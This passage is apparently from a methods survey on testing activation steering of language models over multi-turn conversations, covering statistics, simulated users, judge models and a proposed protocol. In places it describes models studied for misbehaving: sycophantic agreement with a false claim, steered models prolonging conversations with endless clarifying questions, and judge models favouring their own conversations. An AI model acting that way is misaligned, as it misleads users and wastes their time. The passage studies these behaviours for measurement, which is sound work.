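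In the SU condition, where steering was on for the first reply and off for the second, gratitude was 21 points above the baseline. The published figures combine the two replies, so much of this increase may come from the first. Scoring the second reply alone would show whether the effect lasts after steering is removed.

### Where the factor of 20 comes from

The gain of 0.46 is a rise from 0.19 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The 0.19 comes from a condition labelled "Baseline", which is separate from UU and appears to be the model with a written instruction to be supportive. If so, the gain is measured against prompting rather than the unsteered model.

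An earlier version of the paper reports chi-squared tests for gratitude in the multi-turn support conversations. The chi-squared statistic is larger when two groups differ more, and must exceed about 3.8 to be significant in a single test. It was 542 for steering against the "Baseline" condition, but only 3.09 for steering against UU. With 1,102 conversations in each condition, 3.09 corresponds to a difference of at most about 4 percentage points. If gratitude is representative of the politeness measure, the like-for-like gain is no more than about 0.04, roughly twice the single-turn gain of 0.021.

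A factor of 20 is also hard to believe because there are only two replies. If the first gained 0.021, as in the single-turn test, the second would have to gain about 0.90 to bring the average gain to 0.46. Added to the starting rate of 0.19, that would come to more than 100% of replies.

Sentiment is even harder to compare because the current version of the paper measures it differently in the two settings. In the single-turn test, the score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, according to a word list. In the multi-turn test, a trained classifier labels each reply as positive or negative. A ratio between these two scores would be meaningless. In the multi-turn test, sentiment reached about 0.78 both with and without steering.

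The earlier version seems to have used the classifier in both settings, and its results suggest that steering weakens over several turns. For sentiment in the support conversations, the chi-squared statistic for steered against unsteered replies was 241 in the single-turn test and 0.04 in the multi-turn test. The multi-turn test had a tenth as many conversations, which lowers the statistic, but an effect of the same size would still have given about 24. Across the two emotional tasks, 10 of 14 yes/no measures of tone and politeness differed significantly from the unsteered model in single replies, and none did over several turns. That version described the multi-turn effects as "attenuated". The current version lists effects that "persist and compound across turns" among its contributions, but one of its appendices states that steering "does not compound or suppress across turns".

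The conversations also differed. The single-turn emotional test used 11,002 dialogues, while the multi-turn test used the last tenth of the dialogues that had at least five turns. The last tenth isn't a random sample, and people who exchange many messages may be discussing something more serious than people who exchange two. For the negotiations, the researchers also required the seller to have lowered the price at least once, though the earlier version applies this filter to both settings. This selection could raise or lower the apparent effect. Scoring single replies in the same 1,102 multi-turn dialogues would remove the problem.

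### The negotiations, like for like

The negotiation results allow a better comparison, because the paper scores the same markers in both settings and reports the unsteered model in each.

| Marker | Single-turn, unsteered → steered | Effect, in points | Multi-turn, UU → SS | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15% → 44% | 29 | 18% → 51% | 33 |
| Hedging | 22% → 41% | 19 | 25% → 48% | 23 |
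| Apologising | 8% → 31% | 23 | 10% → 36% | 26 |
| Indirect requests | 11% → 37% | 26 | 12% → 45% | 33 |
| Directness | 48% → 19% | −29 | 47% → 21% | −26 |
| Dismissiveness | 23% → 9% | −14 | 22% → 8% | −14 |

Four effects are somewhat larger over two replies than over one, one is the same and one is smaller. The largest increase, for indirect requests, is about a quarter. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the percentages in a related table fit about 271 conversations per condition, not the 515 the paper describes. The table is good evidence that the steered style persisted into a second reply, but little evidence that it grew stronger.

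More polite bargaining didn't clearly produce better deals. In the single-turn test, steering improved the average price by 0.83 percentage points, from −0.31% to 0.52% relative to the price in the original dialogue. Both buyers did better in the multi-turn test, but the unsteered buyer improved more, reaching 0.25% compared with 0.71% for the steered buyer. The effect shrank to 0.46 points and was no longer significant. The buyer and seller reached agreement in fewer than 7% of conversations in either condition, so both averages reflect very few deals.

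### What human raters thought

Three people also rated 200 replies from the emotional conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged the content, how well it fitted the conversation, its emotional tone and how natural it sounded. The overall averages were:

| Condition | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Steered (SS in the multi-turn test) | 3.53 | 3.44 |
| Unsteered (UU in the multi-turn test) | 2.54 | 3.08 |
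| Prompted | 2.20 | 3.21 |
| Steered minus unsteered | 0.99 | 0.36 |

By this measure, the advantage of steering was nearly three times as large in single replies as over several turns. The gap narrowed mainly because the unsteered average rose by 0.54, which accounts for 86% of the change. The steered average fell by only 0.09. The prompted model improved even more than the unsteered one, by 1.01 points.

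The ratings don't show why the baseline rose. A second exchange gives the model more to respond to, so even an unsteered reply may sound more attentive. The longer conversations may also have been easier to answer well.

These averages are very uncertain, however. Each condition had only 10 to 46 rated replies, and no multi-turn difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Steering's single-turn advantage over the unsteered model wasn't significant either (p = 0.115), although steering did score significantly higher than prompting. The human ratings therefore can't establish that the effect shrank, but they are evidence against the claim that it grew twentyfold, unless people barely notice the kind of politeness that the program counts.

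That last possibility is worth taking seriously because the raters judged the quality of the replies, not how polite they were. A trait can become more frequent while the replies get worse, as happened with CCS in the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues.

### When an effect should compound

None of this means that compounding is impossible. One way it can happen is through the other person. A warm reply may lead a friend to say more about a problem, which gives the model more to be warm about. (The model's tendency to imitate its own steered replies can have a similar effect without any help from the user.)

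A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Let d be the direct effect of steering on each reply, and let g be the fraction of one turn's effect that carries over to the next through the other person's answer:

E(t + 1) = d + g × E(t)

At turn 1 there is nothing to carry over, so E(1) = d. With d = 2, the effect develops as follows:

| Carry-over (g) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Eventually |
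|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

A single-turn test would give 2 in all three cases. When g is between −1 and 1, the effect settles at d / (1 − g). With g at 0.5, the first reply shows half the eventual effect. A negative g could describe a user who finds the warmth excessive and responds coolly, which gives the next reply less to build on. If g is 1 or more, the effect keeps growing until the model can't express the trait any more strongly.

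The value of g depends on the person as much as on the steering vector, and in *From Passive to Persuasive* the researchers partly set it through their instructions to Mistral. They told Mistral to share more details if Llama was supportive and to become more reserved if Llama was cold. When Mistral played the seller, it was to consider a sensible counter-offer if the buyer was polite and to stand firm if the buyer was rude. These instructions are a reasonable picture of how people behave, but they build the feedback into the test. A real seller might take politeness for weakness and hold out for more.

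The steering effect did not clearly compound, which is somewhat surprising given that Mistral, the conversation partner, was primed to reward warmth. Two replies allow only one round of feedback. The unsteered model may also have been supportive enough to make Mistral open up, which would have helped both versions and kept the difference between them small. Feedback adds to the steering effect only if the partner responds differently to the steered model than to the unsteered one.

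### Behaviour that exists only across turns

Some behaviours can only be measured over a whole conversation, such as how many turns a model takes to answer a request. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, steered four models towards asking clarifying questions. A separate model played the user and decided after each reply whether it had fully answered the original request. The models needed 1.0 to 1.1 turns on average without steering. Steering made conversations 8.6 times as long on average and 9.9 times as long in the worst case.

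A single reply can't show this effect, because a clarifying question is often a sensible response to a vague request. The problem becomes visible when the model is still asking questions at turn 8.

Small differences between replies can also become large differences in length. Suppose that a model asks another question instead of answering with the same probability q at every turn. The average conversation then lasts

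1 / (1 − q) turns

If a conversation ends at the first reply without a question, it lasts 2 turns on average when the model asks a question in half its replies. At 90% the average is 10 turns, and at 95% it is 20. The increase from 90% to 95% would look minor in a single-turn test, yet it doubles the average length of the conversation. This can happen even if the steering vector has the same effect at turn 10 as at turn 1.

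The figure of 9.9 depends heavily on the experiment's design. Coalson and colleagues stopped every conversation after 10 turns, so the steered models were close to the maximum and might have gone on longer. But the simulated user kept answering questions, while many real people would have given up or gone elsewhere. The researchers say they wanted to measure the models' tendency to prolong a conversation, not to predict how long users would put up with it.

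## Choosing the conversations and the simulated user

The result of a multi-turn test depends on where the user's side of the conversation comes from, as with the endlessly patient simulated user of Coalson and colleagues. The main options are:

| Source | Stays constant | Varies | Effect measured | Failure it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of follow-up questions | User's messages | Model's replies | Total effect, without the user's reactions | Trouble that starts when a user reacts to the steered behaviour |
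| Replayed transcript | Entire history | Next reply | Current-reply effect | Faults that build up over the steered model's own replies |
| Two copies of one model | Opening and instructions | Both sides | Total effect | Clashes with a user who writes unlike the model |
| Separate model with a goal | Opening, goal and user model | Both sides | Total effect for that simulated user | Reactions that the simulator never produces |
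| Real people | Steering, and perhaps the topic | Both sides | Total effect for those people | Rare failures, and harmful ones that would be unethical to provoke |

Xenos and colleagues used fixed questions, and Lampinen and colleagues replayed transcripts. Herbster and colleagues simulated the users with unsteered copies of the tested model, while Liscio and colleagues simulated them with a different model.

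A replay can also reuse only the user's messages and let the model write its own replies. It then works like a fixed list, except that the user wrote those messages in response to another model.

### One false claim, two kinds of user

Suppose researchers steer a model to be less sycophantic, and a user falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The score is the share of conversations in which the model has not yet agreed with the user.

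With a fixed script, the user makes the claim in five messages, each worded slightly differently. Suppose each message gets the steered model to agree 5% of the time and the unsteered model 30% of the time, and that a model never reverses its agreement. After five messages, the steered model has still not agreed in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of its conversations, compared with 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% for the unsteered model.

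A reactive user sends the same first message, then responds to what the model writes. If the model agrees, the user asks for help putting the claim into a school talk. If it disagrees, the user attacks the particular reason it gave. Suppose each of these attacks persuades the steered model 30% of the time and the unsteered model 40% of the time. After five turns, the steered model still disagrees in 0.95 × 0.7⁴ = 23% of conversations, and the unsteered model in 0.7 × 0.6⁴ = 9%.

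| | Turn 1 | Turn 5, fixed script | Turn 5, reactive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 95% | 77% | 23% |
| Unsteered | 70% | 17% | 9% |
| Steering effect, in points | 25 | 61 | 14 |
| Retention | 100% | 242% | 55% |

The single-turn result of 25 points is far lower than the result with the script and higher than the result with the reactive user. The script puts the same pressure on both versions of the model, but the reactive user pushes harder on whichever version resists. A reactive user who accepted a clear explanation and moved on would make the steered model look better again.

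The script also stops making sense once the model agrees, because the user keeps arguing the same point. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with replayed customer chats, where a recorded "yes" or "that one" may not fit a new reply. And the script never reaches the school talk, so it can't show whether the model would help spread the false claim.

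As a compromise, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) saves the opening question and the assistant's first reply for most tasks, and different simulated users continue from there. In a steering test, this would show how a patient and an impatient user respond to the same steered reply.

### Borrowed histories

Even a transcript that still makes sense can carry over the behaviour of the model that produced it. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of requirements that change during a conversation. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock gradually turns into a system for a large business, and the user then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The model has to reject the timetable to pass.

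On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time with a reactive simulated user, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when they wrote only the final reply. They passed 43.5% of the time when fixed templates supplied the user's information, probably because less of that information was vague.

The first three averages are close, but many individual results changed. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's history. The failing model then passed in 45.8% of cases when it received only the user's messages and in 62.5% when it received the whole history. When they instead gave the passing model the failing model's history, it failed in 54.2% of cases with only the user's messages and in 60.4% with the whole history. When a model reused a history from its own earlier run, at most 3.6% of results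 changed.

The experiment did not involve steering, but the steered and unsteered versions of a model also produce different conversation histories. If researchers record conversations with the unsteered version and replay the user's messages to the steered one, as Lu and colleagues did with activation capping, the two may behave more alike than they would in their own conversations, in which case the test would understate the total effect. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which tests role-playing models, avoids this by fixing only the opening and having each model build its own conversation with the simulated user.

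Measuring the current-reply effect still requires shared histories, preferably some from each version.

### The same question with and without a conversation

A score can also fall between turn 1 and turn 8 because the later question is harder. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by asking the same question twice, once on its own and once as the last message in a conversation with up to eight user messages. The messages are on related topics, but each makes sense by itself, so the single prompt leaves out nothing the model needs. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in advance, so every tested model gets the same history.

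A judge model then picks the better of the two answers. If the history made no difference, the answer from the conversation would win about half the time. It won 36.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B. A second version of the test compares the answer from the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the single prompt, to make scores easier to compare between models.

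The earlier replies might have served as good examples for the model. To test this, Graf and colleagues replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scores shifted slightly, but the ranking of the models they checked hardly changed.

A steering test would need four answers to each question, with and without steering, both when the question is asked alone and when it is asked in the conversation. It would also need a score for how much each answer shows the trait, because a judge might prefer the answer that shows less of it. All the answers should have the same length limit, since a longer answer has more room to show the trait.

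The conversation also makes the model's input longer. To separate the two influences, researchers could add a version in which the question follows an unrelated article with as many tokens as the conversation history. An invented set of trait scores shows how this would work:

| | Question alone | After an article | After a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Unsteered | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
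| Steering effect | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The effect is 1.6 points smaller in the conversation than with the question alone. The longer input accounts for 0.4 points of this difference and the conversation itself for the other 1.2. This design measures the current-reply effect.

The design excludes messages such as "make it shorter", which are unclear without the earlier conversation. For conversations that contain them, researchers can put all the user's messages into one prompt. Chen and colleagues did something similar with scenarios that models had consistently failed, and the models then passed a substantial share of them.

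### How simulated users differ from people

Three studies compared simulated users with real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

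| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages (Seshadri and colleagues) | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| User's words per conversation (Liu and colleagues) | 150 | 90 to 2,102 |
| Tasks the assistant completed (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

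Simulated users also praised the assistant more and volunteered more information, which makes them easier to help. In a steering test, a user who is always polite might draw warm replies even from the unsteered model, which would shrink the measured effect of a warmth vector. If the simulated user rarely complains, the test would also fail to show how the steered model responds when someone tells it to stop gushing.

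Simulated users can also understate the assistant's success. The assistant succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants on tasks that it never completed with simulated users. Some of this gap is expected, because Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and another five runs would probably have included some successes. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with people was only 39.0%. The average gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

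The choice of simulator alone can change the result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated user's instructions can matter even more. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) found failures in 19.2% of conversations with an ordinary simulated driver and in 82.7% with one that looked for weaknesses. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the assistant would fail real drivers.

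Simulators do better when given detailed profiles of individual users. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing, and profiled each user's knowledge and style. Adding the profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Evaluation with these simulators cost less than 3% as much as evaluation with people.

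However, the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so the simulator might do less well with new users. The rank correlation also measures only how well the simulator ranks assistants, whereas a steering test depends on how much two versions of a model differ.

Telling a simulator how people behave may not be enough to make it behave like them. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to a simulator's prompt, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of their 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

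### When the simulated user leaves its role

Chat models learn mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and a model playing the user can start writing like the assistant. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied this in conversations between a client seeking advice and a model giving it. They call it "echoing" when one speaker takes on the other's role, such as when the client starts giving advice.

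With an ordinary conversation history, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which models were talking. The average was 47% for two copies of the same model and 33% for mixed pairs. This comparison covers only three models, so it is weak evidence that copies echo more. If the simulated user copied the assistant's warmth in a steering test, the echoing could look like a compounding effect of steering.

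Luo and Laban changed only how they labelled the history. They stored each speaker's name and, before each new message, marked the speaker's own earlier messages as "self" and the others as "partner". Human raters then found no echoing. A judge model still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, so researchers shouldn't rely entirely on a model to check for it.

Relabelling did less to stop the client's personality from drifting. Luo and Laban asked the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, and measured how much its answers changed. Relabelling reduced the change in most cases, but had no reliable effect on the change in motivation for clients played by DeepSeek.

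A simulated user can also fail to follow its assigned goal. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) identified such failures in a review of 52 conversations. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), the simulator left out part of its goal in 37 of 1,230 conversations (3.0%), and the researchers repeated failed conversations until it mentioned everything. Repeating conversations could bias a steering test if the steered model causes more of these omissions, so researchers should report how many they repeated for each version of the model.

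Chen and colleagues keep the simulated user on track by splitting its work into three steps. One model interprets the assistant's reply, fixed rules determine what the user does next, and another model writes the user's message accordingly. When they replaced the model behind this simulator, pass rates changed by at most 4 points.

### A steered model and real people

Some changes appear only when the same people talk with the model repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a vector that made Llama-3.1-70B either more or less inclined to form a relationship with the user, for example through humour and claims to have feelings. They recruited 2,028 adults in the UK, assigned each to one of five steering strengths, and had them talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday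 for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered the other way. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the others more engaging. Over the same period, people also became sadder when conversations ended, particularly with the relationship-seeking versions.

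A simulated user who starts afresh in each conversation would show none of this. But the ratings measure how people felt, so they don't show that the model itself became less warm. The comparison is also between versions steered in opposite directions, with no unsteered baseline.

Kirk and colleagues used simulated users to test a narrower question, whether a user could change the model's steered style by asking. When the user asked for a different style partway through, the scores of prompted models fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, while the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25. However, this test used a steering strength of 1.5 in either direction, and the conversations with real people went no higher than 1.0.

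### Checking a simulator

Researchers can look for several kinds of fault before they rely on a simulated user:

1. Give the simulator a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, have it write that message, and compare the result with the original. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding assistants, does this for every user message and also has the simulator write three in a row.
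2. Compare whole simulated conversations with real ones for length, tone, complaints and how they end. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends using both this check and the first. Faults are easier to spot in a whole conversation, but the assistant may have caused them.
3. Test whether the simulator reacts. *SWE-WhatIf* pairs it with one assistant that repeats actions the real user objected to and another that avoids them. For steering, researchers could pair it with a very warm and a very cold version of the model and see whether its messages change.
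4. Damage the simulator deliberately, for example by altering its profile, and see whether the checks notice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses this approach.
5. Repeat a small part of the experiment with people. Zhou and colleagues advise covering every subject area and including both easy and hard tasks. In a steering test, the main thing to confirm is how the effect changes between early and late turns.

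### Sampling conversations from real use

Public collections of chatbot logs can supply realistic topics. Liu and colleagues took English conversations from two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, sorted them by the type of opening request and grouped them by topic. They then hand-picked conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task.

The researchers ended up with 50 to 95 conversations on each of 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. That gives good coverage, but an estimate of the average steering effect should weight each subject by its share of actual use. The real conversations averaged 7 turns after the researchers removed the short ones, so 7 turns is not the typical length of a chat.

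Conversation length also depends on the kind of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* used two sets of real sessions, with medians of 7 and 26 user turns. In the set with longer sessions, the middle 80% ran from 8 to 65 turns, so a ten-turn test would stop well before most of those sessions ended.

Random sampling can leave too few long conversations to study. If 80% of a service's conversations have one to three turns, 15% have four to ten, and 5% are longer, a random sample of 120 would contain about six from the longest group. Researchers could instead take 40 from each group, calculate the average effect in each, and combine the averages with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

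Logs also show how users behave. Graf and colleagues read more than 200 conversations and found that users often refined one piece of work or explored a subject through follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues labelled each user message as praise, a complaint, a request to try again and so on. A simulated user could do each of these as often as the real users did. For the sycophancy test, the logs could show how often people accept a correction and how often they repeat their claim.

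Conversation lengths taken from an unsteered model's logs may still be wrong for a steered one. Steering towards clarifying questions made conversations much longer, and a vector that makes replies colder could make users leave early. Researchers can compare the steered and unsteered models over a fixed number of turns, but they should also let some conversations continue until the user stops.

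## Conditions, measures and sample sizes for a multi-turn test

This proposed protocol tests one steering vector on one model in ten-turn conversations. It draws on the strengths and faults of the experiments described so far, none of which used all of it.

1. State the main comparison in advance. Here it is the steering effect at turn 1 minus the average effect over all ten turns, so a positive result means that the first reply overstates the effect. Fix the scoring thresholds at the same time.
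2. Collect 130 opening requests that resemble the intended use, and set 30 of them aside for tuning.
3. Choose the steering strength and the wording of the prompts on full ten-turn conversations from the tuning set.
4. Run the other 100 openings under all six conditions listed below. Use the same script or simulated user, the same length limit and the sampling settings of the intended service.
5. Keep the KV cache from turn to turn, and record which tokens the vector acts on.
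6. After turn 5, copy each steered conversation and continue it without steering. Do this once with the original cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the same text without steering.
7. At turn 10, have the steered and the unsteered model each answer after both the steered and the unsteered history. Process the histories without steering, so that the vector acts only on the new reply. This gives the current-reply effect.
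8. Rate every reply for the trait, fluency and relevance in separate judge calls. Measure repetition with a program, and rate task success once per conversation.
9. Have people rate a sample of early and late replies without knowing which condition they come from.
10. Keep every conversation in the analysis. If one breaks down and cannot continue, count its remaining turns as failures.
11. Calculate intervals by resampling whole conversations.
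12. Publish the effect at each turn, retention, the worst turn and the share of conversations that fail at any point.

Step 10 prevents dropped conversations from biasing the results. If 20 of 100 steered conversations collapse at turn 6 and the researchers drop them, the later averages cover only the remaining 80, and steering looks more durable than it is.

### The six conditions

| Condition | What it shows |
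|---|---|
| Unsteered | The baseline at every turn |
| Prompted once | How steering compares with a request that a user makes at the start |
| Prompted every turn | How steering compares with an instruction that a company adds to each message |
| Steered throughout | The total effect |
| Steered, then switched off | Whether the earlier conversation sustains the trait |
| Random vector of equal size | Whether any disturbance this large would have a similar effect |

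The test needs both prompting conditions because they can give opposite rankings, as they did in *DIAL*.

The random vector is most useful as a control for fluency. If it ruins the text as quickly as the real vector does, the damage comes from the size of the disturbance, and a better direction may not help. The random vector added at each token should have the same length as the real one. Using ten random vectors, each for ten openings, is safer than relying on one. Yang and colleagues used a different "Random" control. They shuffled the labels on the training examples and then took the difference of means as usual, which tests whether the labels matter.

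Neither control is perfect. A random direction is nearly at right angles to most of the features the model uses, so it may do less damage than a vector for an unrelated concept. Researchers with the resources for a seventh condition could use it to test such a vector.

The two versions of the switched-off condition separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text, a separation Berg and Kaiser also made. If a service discards its cache between messages and rebuilds it with steering at the same tokens, the cached values will be the same apart from rounding, so the important choice is whether to steer the history.

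### Choosing the strength on whole conversations

Steered replies build up in the context, so a strength that suits the first reply can be too high by turn 10. An invented set of joint scores shows the consequence, for a trait that the unsteered model never displays:

| Strength | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Average over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
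| 1.0 | 72% | 14% | 43% |

For the same vector, tuning on first replies selects a steering strength of 0.8, while tuning on conversations selects 0.6. At the lower strength, retention is 89% rather than 50%, and the first reply overstates the average by 6% rather than a third.

Luck can exaggerate the difference further. Suppose five steering strengths all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The best of the five measured scores will be about 66% on average. If researchers report that figure as the turn-1 result and then take a new measurement at turn 10, the score will seem to fall by about 6 points even if the true score is still 60%. The tuning conversations must therefore be separate from the test conversations.

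The tuning conversations contain first replies at every strength, so researchers can find the strength they would have chosen from a single-turn test without further runs. If it differs from the strength chosen on full conversations, they should run the steered condition at both. Results at the single-turn strength show how far ordinary single-turn tests overstate the effect, and results at the other strength show how much of that overstatement tuning on full conversations removes.

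Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns may benefit from a steering strength, α, that decays over time. A simple version multiplies α by a fixed fraction after each turn, which adds another parameter to tune.

### Measures and thresholds

The trait, fluency and relevance ratings can keep AxBench's 0-to-2 scales, but the rater has to judge relevance to the user's latest message in the context of the conversation. A reasonable limit for repetition is the level that 95% of unsteered replies at the same turn stay below, because repetition naturally rises as the history grows. Task success means that the user has what they wanted by the end of the conversation, such as a usable letter to a landlord. A program should check success wherever the task allows it.

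A reply then passes the joint score if it gets at least 1 each for the trait, fluency and relevance, and stays under the repetition limit. Some traits don't belong in every reply. In an honesty test, for example, researchers should decide in advance which turns give the model something to hide, and score the trait only on those turns.

The threshold for the trait can change the conclusion completely. Suppose that the average trait score falls from 8 out of 10 at turn 1 to 6.5 at turn 10, and that individual replies vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These are the shares of replies that pass:

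| Threshold | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 99.9% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 or more | 84% | 31% | 37% |

Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the data could report either result. Publishing the average alongside the joint score also helps, because the average doesn't depend on a threshold.

### What the judge should see

To rate relevance and task success, the judge needs the whole conversation. Dongre and colleagues gave their judge the user's goal, the full history, a reference reply and the reply to be rated. These inputs suit a relevance rating, but they asked for a single score from 1 to 5 that combined relevance, accuracy and fit with the user's profile. Experience with combined ratings in AxBench suggests scoring the three separately.

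The judge needs only the reply to score fluency. To score the trait, it should usually see the reply, the definition of the trait and any necessary facts, such as what the model is concealing. It should usually not see earlier replies, because nine replies about islands could make a vague tenth one seem to be about islands too. The judge should never see the condition or the turn number.

Shortening the conversation history shown to the judge to save money is risky. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gave its judge only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. A conversation with twenty replies of 300 tokens each has roughly 24,000 characters, so a similar rule would remove about half of it. The study mainly found that its evaluation passed too many failures, and missing evidence would make failures harder to catch.

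The judge also needs a fresh context for each rating. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes/no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use, either in a new chat or after 5 to 50 earlier questions that mostly had the same answer. The earlier answers changed the probability of "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as strong on items where the model was unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes this as a pull towards the earlier answers, but the published average is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from them. A shift in either direction could create a false trend or hide a real one if a judge rated ten turns in one chat.

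### How judges err on long conversations

An automated judge can miss most of the faults that develop over several turns. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with thorough human review on test conversations with a coffee chain's ordering assistant. The judge caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another. It did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as answering in the wrong language, than with those that involved several turns, such as losing track of the order.

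The judge had often detected the problems, however, and wrote 114 notes about faults in the order or its confirmation across 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of them as tone problems, and the final pass/fail check ignored the ratings. This is one company's system, and a better form might have caught far more. A steering test therefore needs a separate category for every failure of interest. For example, a form that covers only warmth and fluency has no category for a steered model forgetting that the user is allergic to nuts.

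Other studies report much better agreement. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the judge and one of the authors compared responses in multi-turn chats and agreed on 74 of 80 comparisons for quality and 75 of 80 for relevance. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), two further models rated 200 outputs from long dialogues and agreed with the main judge 94.0% and 91.5% of the time. But the disagreements were concentrated in subtle stylistic drift in a persona, which is close to what many steering tests measure. Pairs of judges in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) disagreed on 10% to 22% of final turns, mostly where the model's position was ambiguous. High overall agreement is therefore weaker evidence of reliable judging when a trait fades gradually than when it is plainly present or absent.

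The judge should be a different model from the one being steered, because models also favour their own conversations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models on conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. In all 32 combinations of model and length, the model ranked its own conversation higher than outside judges did, with no consistent trend by length. In a steering test, both versions come from the same model, but heavily steered text may look less like that model's usual writing, so the model could favour the unsteered version if it were the judge.

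When measuring retention, the main concern with the judge is whether its accuracy changes between turns. Suppose that 60% of steered replies show the trait at both turn 1 and turn 10, but the judge detects 95% of these at turn 1 and only 80% at turn 10, where the trait is mixed with other material. The measured rate would fall by 9 points, from 57% to 48%, even though the true rate had not changed.

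Researchers can test a judge by planting faults in conversations. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations, one of which contained a single deliberate flaw, and asked 21 models to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weaker judges attributed far too many flaws to evasiveness. None of four rewritten prompts raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to that of the previous version, Opus 4.6, which suggests trying a different judge before spending long on the prompt. A steering test could plant an irrelevant answer or a copied paragraph at turn 2 of some unsteered conversations and at turn 9 of others, then compare how often the judge finds the fault at each turn.

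The human ratings in step 9 serve the same purpose. They cover 200 replies, with 50 from turn 1 and 50 from turn 10 in each of the steered and unsteered conditions. Human ratings are imperfect too. In the human study by Xenos and colleagues, raters who scored the same reply gave the same mark 71% of the time for fluency and 55% for the concept, though only some replies had more than one rater.

If the human sample shows how often the judge errs, a standard correction gives a better estimate of how many replies fail:

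true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge flags 10% of replies, catches half of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies, the implied true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 17%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correction does not help when the judge flags nothing.

### Why 600 replies can count as 57

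Replies in one conversation resemble one another. If the model has started to repeat itself by turn 8, turn 9 will probably be repetitive too, so the ninth reply adds little new information. The design effect measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from survey research:

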